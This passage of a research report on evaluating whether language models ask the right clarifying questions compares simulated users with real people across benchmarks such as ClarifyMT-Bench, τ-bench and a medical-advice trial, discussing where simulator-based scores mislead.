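| Always ask for day, age and home town | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ask only for what is still needed | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The complete requests account for most of the difference in score between the last two strategies. If the test contained only requests with no details, a model that asks the same three questions every time would come within 0.05 of the best possible score.

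For each kind of request, the tester publishes accuracy, final sufficiency and the number of questions. If a model learns that the visit is at the weekend and then answers £12, it will be right half the time, but its answer counts as premature either way. The tester can also report regret relative to the last strategy in the table.

Each model takes the test three times. Conversations about the same price list aren't independent, so the margin of error has to be calculated from the variation between lists. For a model that is right 80% of the time on requests that state nothing, the standard error would range from 1.8 points if all the conversations were independent to 6.3 points if every conversation about the same list had the same result.

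Before using the task, the tester runs a few models with the menu switched off. If their accuracy is clearly above 25% on requests that state nothing, the program is leaking the answer, perhaps through a record that it prints by mistake. The tester then runs the models on the complete requests. If a model gets those wrong, its other failures may have nothing to do with asking questions.

Current models would probably get nearly all of the complete requests right, so comparing the two scores would be as uninformative as it was for MT-InfoSeek's logic problems. To test the central hypothesis, the price lists would need rules hard enough that models' scores differ substantially even on the complete requests. These could include family tickets, memberships that override other discounts and prices that depend on the length of the visit.

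## Simulated users and real people

In the museum test, a program can play the visitor because the model picks its questions from a menu. When a model asks questions in its own words, the simulated user has to understand them, so most interactive tests use another language model to answer them.

### Why testers simulate the user

Unlike simulated conversations, records of real ones contain what people actually wrote. But *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out that a record can't show how the user would have replied to a different question. Suppose a chatbot guessed that the person looking for parking near 72nd Street was in New York. The record shows the person's reaction to that guess, but it contains no reply to a newer model that asks which city they mean.

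A simulated user can reply to any question, and a tester can run the same task a thousand times. The simulated user's instructions usually contain a role, some hidden facts and rules for revealing them. In one travel-planning test, the simulated user wants a trip for two people to two cities in New York, likes Mexican and Indian food, and has $6,300 to spend. The agent doesn't see these details at the start. Under a typical rule, the simulated user begins with a vague request and leaves the agent to ask for more.

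Each part of these instructions can distort a score. Developers trained the model that plays the user to be a helpful assistant, and it tends to stay helpful as the user. If it volunteers facts, an agent that never asks questions can score as well as one that asks good ones.

The hidden facts also specify exactly what matters to the simulated user. A real traveller may not have settled on a budget, or may get a date wrong. Double-checking the date would then prevent a bad booking, but it wastes a question when the simulated user never makes mistakes.

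The simulated user's rules for revealing facts affect which style of questioning works best. Asking for several facts at once brings no benefit if the user gives only one per reply, and a tenth question does no harm if the user never loses patience. In the travel test, the simulated user rates the agent's progress and quits when the ratings get too low, but the score then depends on how much patience the tester chose to give the user.

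### Users who don't cooperate

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested how models deal with unhelpful replies. They collected 1,020 unclear requests in four groups:

- linguistic, such as a request for information about "the seal", which could be an animal or a stamp
- intent, such as a request for help with a report of no stated kind
- contextual, such as asking how to reach London without giving a starting point
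- epistemic, where the user relies on knowledge or standards that the model may not share, such as a request for a "good" film

Luo and colleagues call all of these ambiguity, although several are underspecified as this report uses the term. A fifth group covers unclear replies. Each request continues in six ways, one for each kind of user, for a total of 6,120 short dialogues.

The table gives example replies from someone who wants a three-day trip and has just been asked a clarifying question. The percentages are how often each model then chose correctly between asking again and answering.

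| User | Example reply | Right choice | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Kyoto, 12–14 March, $800, temples | Answer | 70.4 | 36.8 | 48.7 | 96.6 |
| Vague | Somewhere in Japan, early spring | Ask | 85.1 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 36.5 |
| Off-topic | Is Japan safe at the moment? | Ask | 90.9 | 96.1 | 94.5 | 60.3 |
| Contradictory | Cheap, or actually, make it fancy | Ask | 88.7 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 42.4 |
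| Factually wrong | Kyoto, near the Eiffel Tower | Ask | 88.7 | 93.7 | 83.7 | 38.8 |
| Refuses | Anything is fine, just plan it | Answer | 39.0 | 35.6 | 14.5 | 72.9 |
| Average | | | 77.1 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 57.9 |

Luo and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to answer too early holds for Qwen2.5 7B, but Claude and Gemini more often asked when they should have answered. Gemini asked again in about 85% of cases where the user had declined to say more. A model that always asked would average 67%, better than two of the ten models tested and only ten points below the best.

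Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy drops sharply as the dialogue goes on, from 78% at the first turn to 57% at the second for GPT-4.1. Most of this drop seems to come from counting a second turn as correct only when the first was also correct. For all ten models, the second-turn figure is within a point of first-turn accuracy multiplied by the average in the table's last row, as this method would produce. On its own, GPT-4.1's second-turn accuracy was 72%, and Llama 3.1 8B improved from 53% to 71%.

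The dialogues are also fixed in advance, so a model that asks a better question doesn't get a better reply. In RegretBench, by contrast, the vague and contradictory users do reply to the model's own question. Luo and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 71% to 88% with a system that includes a step that guesses which of the six types of user is speaking. The type of user determines the right choice in their test, so this step would probably help less with people who don't fit a type.

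### The same tasks with people and simulators

Researchers have compared simulated and real users on τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model normally plays the customer. An agent changes orders or flight bookings in a database and passes if the database ends up in the right state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable.

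The simulated customers were easier to deal with. They gave more details at once and complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained polite phrases, compared with 15%. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct such habits by describing them in GPT-5-mini's instructions. Some habits became more lifelike, but the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its results matched people's less closely.

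People also disagreed with the automatic grade. They judged 71% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither judgement is obviously right, because customers can't see the database and some of τ-bench's stored answers are faulty.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator also affects the agent's score. GPT-4o, as the agent, had a success rate of 67.0% on the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

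They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. They had picked three tasks from each level of success with simulated users, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, so the simulated average was 50%. With American participants the agent averaged 45.2%, close to the simulated figure, but the match was poor at some levels. Its success rate was 31% on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and only 39% on those it had completed 60% of the time. Chance probably explains part of this, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth attempt.

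A single score from simulated users also hides differences between people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They judged the user mainly responsible for 62% of the failures with people but 40% of those with simulated users. An agent that checks what customers tell it may therefore be more useful in practice than a simulation suggests.

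Participants in both studies acted out a written task, so they knew more precisely what they wanted than many customers do. The results show that testing with simulated users can give the wrong success rate. Because each study tested only one agent with people, the results don't show whether such testing would also rank two agents in the wrong order.

### Simulators trained on real conversations

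Researchers can simulate users by training a model on messages that real users wrote, instead of telling an assistant to act like a user. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) did this with WildChat in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They then rewarded their simulator, UserLM-2.0, for conveying the whole task and for writing messages that a detector classified as coming from a real user. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because a simulator soon learns to exploit a fixed one.

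Real users revealed 56% of their task in the first message, while two general models acting as users revealed 70 to 77%. If a task has four facts, a real user would reveal roughly two of them and a simulated user three, so an agent may need only half as many questions with the simulated user.

Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if it covers at least 80% of the task, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying the instructions, and is classed as human by at least one of three detectors. Valid conversations made up 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's, 6.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 80.2% of real ones. UserLM-2.0's share fell to 12.6% on tasks with seven parts.

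Even if a simulated user sounds like a WildChat user, an assistant may score differently with it than with real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the assistants while writing a blog post, a story or a personal statement.

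Training with a model playing the user raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same simulated user. But people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from WildChat won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one. Using a larger role-playing model didn't produce a clearly better assistant.

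Suh and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be checked without testing on people. The first assistant scored 72.9 when paired with the WildChat simulator, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. An improvement that shrinks with a different simulated user may not carry over to people. Role-played users can still be useful for training, since CollabLLM was trained with them and did well in its trial with people.

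### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison of models alone, models with people and models with simulated people. It reports a randomised study with 1,298 adults in Britain.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions without knowing the intended answers. Participants read a scenario as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search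 engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

| Correct, % | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: model alone | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Relevant condition: mentioned in the conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Relevant condition: participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Course of action: model alone | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
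| Course of action: participant's final answer | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

Chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group, although even there fewer than half of the answers included one.

#### What the conversations lost

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but they mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with users. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Models also misread messages or reacted differently to similar ones. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed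 around the brain in nearly the same words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was larger. People often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when a model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the ones participants chose weren't much more likely to be correct. Better questions from the model might have reduced the first loss but would have done little to reduce the second.

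The scoring probably exaggerates the total loss, because one correct condition was enough and wrong ones carried no penalty, which favored long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

#### How well did simulated patients predict this?

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told the model that it had no medical knowledge, must not invent symptoms and should use everyday language. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants.

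Simulated patients were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. If simulated patients chose the right course of action 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real participants using the same model did so only 2 to 3 points more often. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no visible relationship to real participants' success. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios, and simulated patients nearly always got a scenario right in all ten runs or in none, so there were few intermediate scores to compare.

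GPT-4o still has medical knowledge when it is instructed to simulate a user who has none. It probably still identified which symptoms were worth mentioning and which suggested condition fitted best, the two tasks that real people found hard.

Ordinary exam questions were no better at predicting the results with people. The models usually passed on 236 questions about the same conditions, but their scores were largely unrelated to those results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions, while people using it answered correctly less than 20% of the time.

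#### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a lot since. A current model might ask for the missing symptoms and explain its conclusion more clearly, but it is less certain that people would act on that conclusion.

Newer tests cover only part of this question. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) gave GPT-5.2, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini 3 models 17 triage scenarios, both as exam questions and as messages in a patient's style. They object that an earlier test, which reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated 51.6% of emergencies, forced the model to pick a letter and kept it from asking clarifying questions. Their test is closer to ordinary use, but its messages were written in advance, so it can't show what a worried person would leave out.

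*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks skip the step in which a doctor finds out what is wrong. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of them. A test that begins with a tidy case description leaves out most of the work of gathering that information.

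### Trials, field studies and records

The available methods differ mainly in how real the user is and how easily someone can repeat the test.

| Method | Can users reply to new questions? | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Yes | High | Low to moderate |
| Trial with set tasks | Yes | Moderate, with new participants | Real people, invented needs |
| Field study | Yes | Low | High |
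| Past conversations | No | High | Real messages, but written to older models |

Simulation is usually the cheapest option, but the savings can be small when the conversations have to be realistic. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $205, or about $2 each, because so few of its conversations were valid. UserLM-2.0 lowers the cost to 11 cents per 100. Bean and colleagues paid each human participant £2.25 for up to two scenarios, though recruitment and staff add to that.

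Field studies show what happens when people have something at stake, but they need close supervision and are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in one hospital where doctors watched every chat. The doctors never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot took better histories than a nurse or a form. Bean and colleagues' trial could show that the chatbots didn't help because it had a control group.

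Zhou and colleagues recommend a sensible compromise in which testers use simulated users to compare many agents, repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each subject with people, and report whether the ranking stays the same. A randomised trial with people should remain the standard for any claim that an assistant helps them.

### Which findings depend on the simulator

If simulated users reveal too much and complain too little, they make the test easier, and a model that still misses needed facts would probably do no better with real people. The evidence that models often fail to ask is therefore fairly reliable. HiL-Bench's oracle, by contrast, is stricter than a real colleague, who might supply the missing detail even if the question were slightly wrong. The benchmark's pass rates may be too low, but they still show which models noticed that something was missing.

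Large score differences measured with simulated users are more reliable than small ones. Li, Gong and colleagues' database agent improved by more than 50 points when it could inspect the data and ask questions, and a moderately unrealistic simulated user probably doesn't explain all of that gain. But changing the simulator alone moved τ-bench scores by nine points, so a five-point lead between models means little until tests with real users confirm it.

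The right number of questions is much less certain, because it depends on how soon real users get annoyed, give careless answers or leave. Someone would also have to run those split conversations with people to settle the objection that Laban and colleagues' simulated user never corrects a wrong guess.

Tests of information-seeking also usually end when the model gives its answer. In Bean and colleagues' trial, models often mentioned a relevant condition that people then left out of their own answers. A model could ask every necessary question, reach full final sufficiency and name the right illness, and the patient might still stay at home when they needed an ambulance.
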